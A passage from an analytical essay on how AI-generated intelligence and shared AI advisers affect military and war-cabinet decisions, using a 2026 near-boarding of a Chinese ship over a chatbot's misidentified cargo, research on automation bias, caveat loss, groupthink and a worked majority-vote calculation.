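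An AI assessment can also look like corroboration. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources (quoted in Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). A reader of the ship report could easily have thought this had been done, because the report drew on two kinds of source, but the chatbot had supplied the link between them.

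The CIA's earlier chatbot, Osiris, which thousands of analysts were using by 2024, could not have mixed sources in this way because, according to Fortune, it ran only on unclassified data that was publicly or commercially available. The Pentagon has since made agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, among the companies involved. CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, so nobody can yet connect the error to those agreements.

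The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional report. Readers tend to take that format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Hasty analysis also used to look hasty, which gave readers a rough clue to its quality. They lose that clue when a model can put any content into polished official prose.

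The report went up the chain of command and around the military. Commanders treated it as accurate and started preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst's headquarters covers the Pacific, while Central Command runs American forces in the Middle East, so some of the people who acted on the report had probably never dealt with the analyst. They would have had no easy way to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo.

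Officials looked more closely only just before the operation. They found that AI had helped to generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the problem, but this looks like a misreading. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's wording, in which officials made the discovery when they examined the analyst's report. Nobody has explained publicly why they took that second look, so it is unclear whether a rule required it, which would mean the safeguards worked, though very late, or whether one person happened to be suspicious and the outcome owed a lot to luck.

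### What the sources said and what is confirmed

The whole account rests on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN, and they did not all vouch for every part of it.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | All four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the preparations to board |
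| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

No official has publicly confirmed any of this. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN no comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, but no details of those cases are public.

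Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Their letter gives CNN's story more political weight but no new evidence, because it cites press reports.

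The remark that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion of what might have followed. A boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China, but an earlier case suggests that such disputes can end peacefully. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks until the two governments agreed to have it inspected in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such ingredients. China was furious, but neither side used force.

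The *Yinhe* also shows that people can make this mistake without a chatbot. AI may still have made it easier, because a single analyst could draw on secret and public material and produce a finished report without involving a colleague who might have raised a doubt. In 2026 the error also came to light during a war, when armed personnel were already preparing to board.

Nobody has said publicly who approved the operation, or whether the president or any cabinet member saw the report. The story is evidence about the staff route, on which AI output enters intelligence before a leader sees it. It concerns a single military operation rather than a decision to go to war, but the president could have faced such a decision within hours of a boarding that went wrong, with the false report as part of the background.

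### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is an obvious explanation for the analyst's failure to catch the error. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computerised aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many students followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

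In the ship case, someone acted on a false output. Failing to act because a tool missed something would be harder to notice in a crisis. If a tool that sifts intercepted messages fails to flag an offer to negotiate, an analyst who relies on it may never look at the message.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested people on simulated decisions to use lethal force. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemy fighters or civilians. One image then reappeared without its marking, and they had to say whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's disagreement was random, so it carried no information.

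Participants nevertheless reversed their judgement in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50, about the level of chance. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and making it more humanlike increased trust only modestly, so people seem willing to defer even to an unimpressive machine.

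The task made deference more tempting than it would be in most intelligence work, because participants had only a fading memory and could not look again. The analyst could have rechecked the manifest. The closest parallel is an official who has to judge a claim quickly without evidence of his own, as a minister often does when he receives an intelligence finding during a crisis.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most likely to defer. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and many then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared how much people relied on the suggestion with their knowledge and experience of AI.

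People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off at the highest levels of knowledge. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how readily people changed their answers.

The participants were members of the public, so the curve may differ for officials with years of experience. If it holds for them, the early period of a rapid rollout is risky, because many people then know enough to use a chatbot but not enough to recognise when it is likely to fail. The Pentagon may be in that period now. The strategy that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, at all classification levels.

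### When people reject it

People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

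Experienced advisers may not simply believe whatever a machine tells them. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people usually gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work discounted the advice more heavily, which made them less accurate. However, the task was numerical forecasting, and the study predates modern chatbots, which can argue for their answers.

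In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, tested what makes officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trust AI for strategic decisions. In the experiment, published in 2025, he used a conjoint design: each officer rated several imaginary systems whose features varied at random, which let him work out how much each feature mattered. The officers were neither generally enthusiastic nor generally hostile. Their trust depended on a combination of the system's technical performance, its purpose and the oversight around it. But they were giving their opinions of systems they had time to consider. Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did when a machine contradicted them, and found them much less discerning.

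How far people trust a machine's advice also depends on the type of question. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared reactions to a robot adviser and a human one. Both groups struggled with the conflict between saving the most lives and respecting moral rules, but participants with the robot often questioned whether a machine could understand morality. One called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". None mentioned following the robot blindly, though people who have deferred to a machine may not realise it, or may find their own reasons for the choice afterwards.

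That participant's distinction between intelligence and advice suggests how AI could influence a decision group that is suspicious of it. A leader might reject a chatbot's recommendation to attack but accept a factual claim that makes an attack look necessary. Once commanders believed the report that the ship was carrying nuclear components, stopping it was a natural response, with or without a recommendation.

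Aversion to AI advice also depends on knowing that it comes from a machine. Participants in these experiments knew when it did, but the commanders in the ship case apparently did not, since officials discovered the use of AI only at the end. The commanders therefore didn't show automation bias in the usual sense, because they trusted what they took to be an analyst's work. The experiments are more relevant to the analyst, who knew where the answer had come from, and to leaders who consult a chatbot directly. When an AI assessment comes up through staff, a general who distrusts AI may give it full weight because it carries a colleague's name.

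Once an AI failure becomes public, officers may start to trust AI assessments too little. *Глюки ШІ мало не спровокували військову операцію США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, reports that Jake Steckler, an army veteran at the research organisation GovAI, told TechCrunch that putting speed of adoption first would probably lead to incidents that make soldiers lose trust in these systems. Officers who remember the ship incident might then dismiss a correct AI warning, or a correct AI assessment that an apparent threat is harmless.

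Neither bias is stronger in every situation. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were greatest in decision-making tasks. The combination did better where people alone had outperformed the AI, perhaps because those people could tell when to ignore it. A leader who knows an adversary well may be able to make that judgement, but one who turns to AI because nobody in the room knows the country probably can't.

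### How caveats are lost

The authority of an assessment also depends on how certain it sounds, and intelligence tends to sound more certain as it moves upward, partly because everyday words for likelihood are vague. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that wrote the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had all approved the phrase, but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

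Ten years later, a decision group made a more damaging mistake of the same kind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. One of the officers responsible later said they had meant about 30 per cent. Kennedy and his advisers saw only the phrase, which sounded like mild approval. Janis blamed the group for failing to test the plan, but the report they read had already left out most of the officers' doubt.

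Doubts can also get lost when one judgement becomes the basis for another. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty in them. The public version of the main Iraq estimate also left out many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that had marked claims as opinion.

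A conclusion can be much less certain than each of the inferences it depends on. Suppose the claim about the Chinese ship depended on three independent inferences: that the chatbot had understood the manifest, that the intercepted signals concerned the same cargo, and that the goods were meant for a weapons programme. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being right (an invented figure), the chance that all three were right would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. An actual report might leave out the inferences and give only the conclusion, which would hide this uncertainty from its readers.

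After Iraq, American intelligence agencies adopted rules to prevent this. A directive called ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. It also assigns numerical ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. These rules help readers as long as the writer follows them, but a model can imitate the required language without doing the analysis. When it writes "likely", it may not have estimated a probability.

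Summarising with AI could remove further caveats. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten models summarise scientific papers and compared the 4,900 summaries with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the findings, for example by turning a result about the patients in one study into a general statement. Three of them did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by humans, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

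Scientific papers differ from intelligence reports, and newer models may summarise more carefully. But staff use the same skill when they condense options for the National Security Council. If an analyst, a headquarters and a council aide each use a model to shorten the text, the same tendency could affect it three times. Nobody appears to have measured this in a real reporting chain.

Readers may then take length and fluency as signs of reliability. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates came closer to the actual accuracy when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

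That last result is a point in AI's favour. A model can attach a probability to each claim, list the evidence against it and update both whenever the evidence changes, which busy analysts often fail to do. The memo on Iran that Alex de Waal obtained from Claude gave a probability range for each outcome, and ranges like these would have helped Kennedy in 1961. But the people and programs that later shorten the text may leave the numbers out. The probabilities also have to be reasonably accurate, because readers can trust a wrong number more than a vague word.

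### Why another reader may not restore the doubt

A common answer to these problems is to keep a human in the loop, requiring a person to approve any AI output before it leads to action. There were already several people between the chatbot and the boarding party. The analyst read the answer, and commanders read the report and treated it as accurate. Each approval made the claim more credible, even though nobody had added any evidence.

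The analyst could see the prompt and the chatbot's full answer, but a commander who receives the finished report sees neither. He can't tell whether the question was loaded or whether a slightly different one would have produced another answer. Even the same question can produce different answers, as the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed, yet a report based on one run looks as reliable as one based on fifty.

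Each reader may also assume that someone else has checked the assessment. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues followed up their flight experiment by comparing two-person crews with people working alone, and the crews made no fewer errors. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the requirement can make a flawed system look legitimate. Several advisers may not be a better safeguard than one reader if they have all consulted the same system.

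Responsibility for the whole process is often unclear. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines the people who fit AI systems into the organisations that decide on the use of force. These "integrators" work between the developers, who may know little about intelligence work, and the users, who may know little about AI. They should make sure the output complements other intelligence, train users to interpret it and plan for failures. Müller and colleagues argue that when something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or a user error and overlook the integrators.

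The ship case invites blame for both the chatbot, which gave a false answer, and the analyst, who passed it on, but it also points to a gap in the organisation. CNN reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. A clear label on AI-derived claims, together with the original prompt and sources, would have given commanders a reason to check before aircraft took off. The senators argued that strong professional standards should keep AI errors out of any intelligence product the agencies distribute. Labels are probably a more realistic aim than complete accuracy, which human analysts have never achieved either.

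The pace of adoption has made such work harder. An August article in CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, still treated whether counterterrorism analysts should make more use of language models as an open question, and called foundational improvements a prerequisite for responsible use. Five months later, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. Officials who support this approach say that the United States must not fall behind China. Experimentation can also show where a tool fails, but it is much less useful if the first sign of failure is a military operation.

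The senators' letter also mentions an American strike on Minab in Iran, which O'Connor reported had killed about 120 children at a school. According to press reports the senators cite, an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Palantir, whose Maven system American forces were using, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The strike happened after the war had begun. Old data could also have misled human planners without AI, so until the findings are public, the strike is weak evidence about either automation bias or the loss of caveats.

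The late check on the ship report worked because the claim was about cargo, which people can verify. Decision groups more often need to know what an adversary intends or how a population will react to an attack. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice on the use of force with codes and ciphers, which have a clear purpose and have failed if the enemy reads the message. But someone who launches a pre-emptive strike because of an AI interpretation of troop movements can almost never find out whether the enemy would have attacked. If the interpretation was wrong, no official can discover that by rereading the report.

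Errors that lead to restraint are even less likely to be discovered. The planned boarding gave officials a reason to re-examine the intelligence. If the chatbot had wrongly described a dangerous cargo as harmless, the ship would have sailed on and nobody would have had the same reason to check. Public cases therefore probably over-represent false alarms, and they cannot show whether AI assessments push governments towards force more often than they lead governments to miss a threat.

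## Conformity when every adviser consults the same system

If five advisers reach the same judgement separately, a leader has good reason to take it seriously. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all asked the same model beforehand, because it is then closer to one judgement repeated five times. Groups agreed on bad decisions long before AI, and whether a shared system makes this worse depends partly on why their members agree.

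### Two reasons to go along with a group

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked them to say aloud which of three other lines matched its length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with it about 32 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). They conformed less often when even one other person gave the right answer.

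In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. They may want the group to accept them, which is normative influence, or they may take the other members' views as evidence of what is true, which is informational influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that normative influence is more likely when others are watching and may grow when the relationship will continue. Both conditions hold for a president's advisers, who speak in front of one another and hope to be invited back.

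An AI assessment acts on informational influence by giving everyone another piece of evidence, which they may count more than once. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge. Agreement among several people is therefore normally some evidence that they are right. Suppose the secretary of state, the defence secretary and the CIA director have each read the same model's forecast and found it persuasive. A fourth adviser who hears them agree may drop his own doubts, although all three opinions rest on one forecast.

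AI advice affects normative influence less directly, because it is the leader, not the model, who can sack an adviser or leave him out of the next meeting. Once the leader has praised an AI assessment, anyone who disputes it is also disputing him. Before then, the assessment might make dissent easier, since an adviser can point to a risk it identifies without presenting it as his own objection.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared pressure from a group of people with pressure from an AI. They gave people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six people who were secretly following a script. Others heard recordings in a robotic voice, presented as an AI system, that gave an answer either alone or with a sentence or two of reasoning. On 12 of the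 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people usually choose.

The AI answers with reasons moved participants about as much as the human majority did, and the AI answers without reasons moved them much less. Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. With the human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that many people were only pretending to agree, compared with 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons. One participant who had heard the AI answers without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

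If the same holds for political advisers, speaking to them one at a time, a common remedy for conformity, would work less well. A private conversation may bring out the doubts of an adviser who was afraid to speak in the group, but an adviser whom the AI has persuaded will repeat its conclusion. The experiment had only about 40 people in each condition, and it can't show whether the persuasion lasted, because they wrote their answers straight after speaking.

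### The Bay of Pigs

Kennedy's decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 was the first case in Janis's book on groupthink. The CIA had begun training the exiles under President Eisenhower to overthrow Fidel Castro. About 1,400 of them went ashore on 17 April. Cuban forces defeated them within three days, killing more than 100 and capturing nearly 1,200.

The plan appealed to Kennedy's advisers partly because they believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape into the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That had been plausible at the original landing site. But Kennedy had asked for a less conspicuous operation, and the CIA had moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. A map of Cuba would have shown that the new site was about 80 miles from the mountains, with a swamp in between.

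Janis found several of the symptoms of groupthink in the discussions. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the plan in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings, where he later recalled "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took Schlesinger aside and told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. Chester Bowles, the under-secretary of state, gave his objections to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who did not pass them on. On 4 April Kennedy let Senator William Fulbright speak strongly against the invasion, but then went round the table asking for opinions instead of having the group discuss what Fulbright had said.

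Both kinds of influence were probably at work. Schlesinger was junior and did not want to annoy cabinet members and generals. The civilians were also new to their jobs, and many assumed that the CIA and the Joint Chiefs knew what they were doing. The CIA had, after all, helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. When the Joint Chiefs raised no clear objection, the others could take that as evidence that the plan was sound.

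Later scholars have questioned how much of this was groupthink. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist, re-examined the case using declassified records and recollections that Janis had not had. He argued that Kennedy was thinking mainly about politics. Kennedy had attacked the Republicans over Cuba during the election campaign, and cancelling a plan he had inherited from Eisenhower, a victorious general, would have made him look weak. The exiles would also have told everyone that he had backed out. On this reading, more open meetings might not have changed his decision.

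The historian Piero Gleijeses offered another explanation in 1995. He concluded that the White House and the CIA had misunderstood each other and agreed to the plan on different assumptions. Kennedy had ruled out sending American forces and thought the exiles could fall back on guerrilla warfare. The CIA's planners expected him to send those forces after all once he faced defeat. In November 1960 the CIA's own Cuba staff had judged that a landing of this kind was unachievable without the Pentagon's participation, and there is no sign that anyone told Kennedy.

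These explanations imply different things about AI. Any adviser who asked a model about an escape to the mountains could have learned about the swamp, whether or not all the advisers used the same model. The CIA's hidden expectation would have been harder to find. If a system had worked from the official planning papers, its answers would probably have rested on the CIA's premises, and every adviser who consulted it would have received the same reassuring account. If Kramer is right, better military advice might have made little difference, because cancelling would have been just as politically damaging.

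### Tests of groupthink and of hawkish bias

A few selected fiascos cannot show that groupthink causes bad decisions, so in 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues looked for stronger evidence. They asked raters to read historians' accounts of several American foreign policy decisions and sort a large set of statements by how well each described the group. The results mostly agreed with Janis about which groups had sought agreement too eagerly, but gave little support to his explanation. Groups with faulty structures and procedures, such as a domineering leader or no settled way of examining options, were more prone to the symptoms, while close-knit groups and groups under threat were not especially prone to them.

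Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow reached a compatible conclusion in their 2010 book *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, which examines 39 foreign policy cases from nine administrations. They linked good and bad outcomes to how the group handled information, and traced that to the leader's psychology and to how he had staffed and organised the group before the issue came up. Both studies rely on people judging a group's process from historical accounts, which are likely to be more critical of decisions that ended badly. Still, they suggest that an AI adviser's effect will depend a good deal on how the group uses it, including who consults it and whether members give their own views first.

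Better procedures may not be enough if every member starts with the same bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments with groups on tendencies that psychologists have linked to support for force. One is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because it came from an adversary. Another is the intentionality bias, a readiness to see harm as deliberate. The experiments also tested whether people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as a leader might by gambling on an attack to reverse a setback.

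Groups were just as biased as individuals. Whether the group had a hierarchy or decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, who also co-wrote the work on polythink, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the results challenge the idea of groups as a panacea.

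Random mistakes tend to cancel out when people pool their judgements, but a bias they all share does not. An AI system could therefore help a group of hawkish advisers if it lacked their bias, and some models recommend less force than others. It could also give a previously divided group a shared bias. The model's tendencies matter more when every adviser listens to it, but conformity does not inherently favour war or restraint. A group that defers to a cautious model may converge on restraint, or miss a real threat.

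### How a shared error spreads through a vote

A simple calculation shows how much a group can lose when its members share a source. Five advisers have to answer a question with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether an adversary will retaliate within a week of a strike. Each of them is right 70 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are. If p is the chance that each adviser is right, the chance of a correct majority is

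10 × p³ × (1 − p)² + 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four advisers are right. With p = 0.7, the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. The group is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for each member. The Marquis de Condorcet described this advantage of majorities in 1785.

Now all five consult one model that is also right 70 per cent of the time. Each adviser independently adopts the model's verdict with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps his own view. When the model is right, an adviser is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. When it is wrong, he can be right only by keeping his own view, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Using these values in the formula, the majority is correct 97 per cent of the time when the model is right and 24 per cent when it is wrong. The overall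 chance of a correct majority is 0.7 × 0.973 + 0.3 × 0.235 = 0.752.

| Situation | Chance that each adviser is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent advisers | 70% | 84% |
| Shared model, when its verdict is right | 85% | 97% |
| Shared model, when its verdict is wrong | 35% | 24% |
| Shared model, overall | 70% | 75% |

The majority is now right 75 per cent of the time, down from 84. Each adviser is still right 70 per cent of the time, so reviewing their individual records would not reveal the decline. The added errors are concentrated in cases where the model is wrong, because the majority is then wrong 76 per cent of the time.

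A more accurate model can make up the loss. If m is the chance that the model is right, the group returns to its original accuracy when 0.973m + 0.235(1 − m) = 0.837. This gives m = 0.815, so the model has to be right about 82 per cent of the time. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the group would also be right about 90 per cent of the time, a clear improvement on the original 84 per cent.

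Unanimous advice also becomes more common but less reliable, which is a problem for a leader who has learned to trust it. With independent advisers, all five agree about 17 per cent of the time, and only 1.4 per cent of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the shared model, all five agree about 35 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of those verdicts are wrong.

The example assumes that advisers defer at random. Good advisers would defer more often when the model is right, which would reduce the loss or turn it into a gain. The figure of 0.5 is also invented, though not absurd. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had crowdworkers in Japan predict people's incomes, reoffending and dating choices before and after seeing AI advice. When a single AI adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 33 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the task. If advisers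 adopted the model's verdict a third of the time, the group would be right 79 per cent of the time.

Real advisers are not independent even without AI, since they read the same intelligence and often share a party and a worldview. A group that starts below 84 per cent for this reason loses less by consulting the same system. A shared model may also give different advisers different verdicts, as the unstable answers in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark suggest. That would restore some variety, but only by making the advice less reliable. War cabinets also seldom vote. If the leader decides alone after hearing everyone, the calculation describes the quality of the advice rather than of the decision.

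### What groups do with AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether discussion makes people more careful with AI. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw COMPAS's prediction, which came from a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, while 92 groups of two or three had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

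The groups relied on the tool more than individuals did, matching its prediction 73 per cent of the time compared with 60 per cent. When the tool was wrong, groups followed it 68 per cent of the time and individuals 53 per cent. Groups also accepted its correct predictions more often. These effects largely cancelled out, partly because the tool was right on only 57 per cent of the cases in the pool. Groups were 57.8 per cent accurate and individuals 55.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

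The chat logs suggest why discussion did not help more. Some groups opened with the tool's prediction and spent the conversation deciding whether to accept it. Members who already agreed with it cited it to win over the others. Groups that were stuck sometimes adopted the prediction to end the disagreement. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one member wrote. The experiment encouraged this because groups could not move on until they had agreed. A divided cabinet under pressure to present the president with a single recommendation has a similar incentive, so AI might reduce polythink there without improving the decision.

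Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the tool's advice, which could help an adviser stand by an unwelcome judgement. Groups whose members weighed the defendants' details differently relied on the tool less, but they were no more accurate. Together with the results of Kertzer and colleagues, this suggests that having a diverse team is not enough to protect against a shared error.

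Groups can also use an algorithm well. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection teams used an algorithmic tool in real cases, and used it better than the laboratory results would predict. Discussion among colleagues seems to have kept the teams using the tool and contributed to its benefits, although the researchers could not compare teams directly with individuals. But child protection workers regularly handle similar cases, while members of a group deciding whether to go to war may face only one or two such choices in their careers, so they have little chance to learn when a system's advice fails.

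Agreement among several AI advisers can itself influence people. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some of their 348 participants panels of three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Three advisers improved accuracy over one on two of the three tasks, and five brought no further improvement.

Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it against a wrong majority when one of the three advisers dissented. In the income task, they kept it 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers agreed and 60 per cent of the time when one dissented. In the other tasks, the figure rose from 42 to 75 per cent and from 32 to 65 per cent. One dissenting machine thus reduced conformity much as one human ally had in Asch's experiments. Some participants said the majority had seemed more likely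 to be right, and others said they had felt pressure to go along, so both kinds of influence may extend to machines.

Each person in that experiment sat alone with a panel. In a decision group, colleagues who had all consulted one model might have the same effect as a unanimous panel, but their agreement would be a weaker reason to conform, because the panel's members had at least been built to differ. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* reports that models in a group can also conform to one another, so asking several copies of a model to debate the question first may not solve the problem.

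### Facts that only one member knows

A group should have an advantage over its members when each of them knows something the others don't, but groups often waste it. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose among candidates for student president. When everyone had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that no member could tell alone who was best, fewer than a quarter did. The groups spent their time on what everyone already knew. Psychologists call this way of dividing facts a hidden profile. The separate clues held by the CIA and the FBI before 11 September 2001 were a real and much larger example.

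AI could help by getting members to share information they have not mentioned. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment with 281 five-person groups whose members held different facts about possible host cities for a sporting event. In some groups, a language model acted as facilitator. Members of these groups shared more information, mainly because the quietest contributed more, but the groups did not choose the best city significantly more often. Sharing more facts was not enough when many remained unshared or the group did not combine them.

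A model that everyone consults before the meeting could have the opposite effect. It would give every member the same background facts and arguments, and groups prefer to discuss information their members already share. The ambassador's memory of how a foreign general behaved in an earlier crisis isn't in the model's answer, so it would be the most likely to go unmentioned. A system with access to every agency's secrets could combine them, but agencies have strong reasons not to grant that access.

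Shared tools can also make specialists think more alike. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied professionals at Procter & Gamble who were developing product ideas. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. Those who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. This is an advantage for a product developer working alone, but in a group deciding on war it could mean that the diplomat and the general submit similar, sensible memos, and that neither presses the consideration he was appointed to represent. In Mintz and Wayne's terms, the members' decision matrices would overlap more, which could help a quarrelling group but harm a harmonious one.

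### Persuasion before the meeting

How often advisers adopt a model's verdict depends partly on how persuasive its arguments are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

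The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, who moved them 8.3 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. The AI systems' advantage was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue, so advisers' knowledge may give them some protection.

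AI's advantage came from the quantity of information it supplied. It wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. Much of this advantage might disappear in a spoken meeting, where people have to take turns. It would matter more beforehand, when each adviser is alone and can ask the AI for as many arguments as he likes.

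The researchers had told the systems to persuade, which a government would not normally ask of an analytical tool. But an adviser could use AI to prepare his case for or against war, and colleagues with less persuasive help might give way even if they had the better argument. If several members of the group separately consulted a system that favored one side, each would move toward that side. They could then arrive at the meeting already in agreement, without having felt any pressure from the group.

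### An AI "Kissinger" at the table

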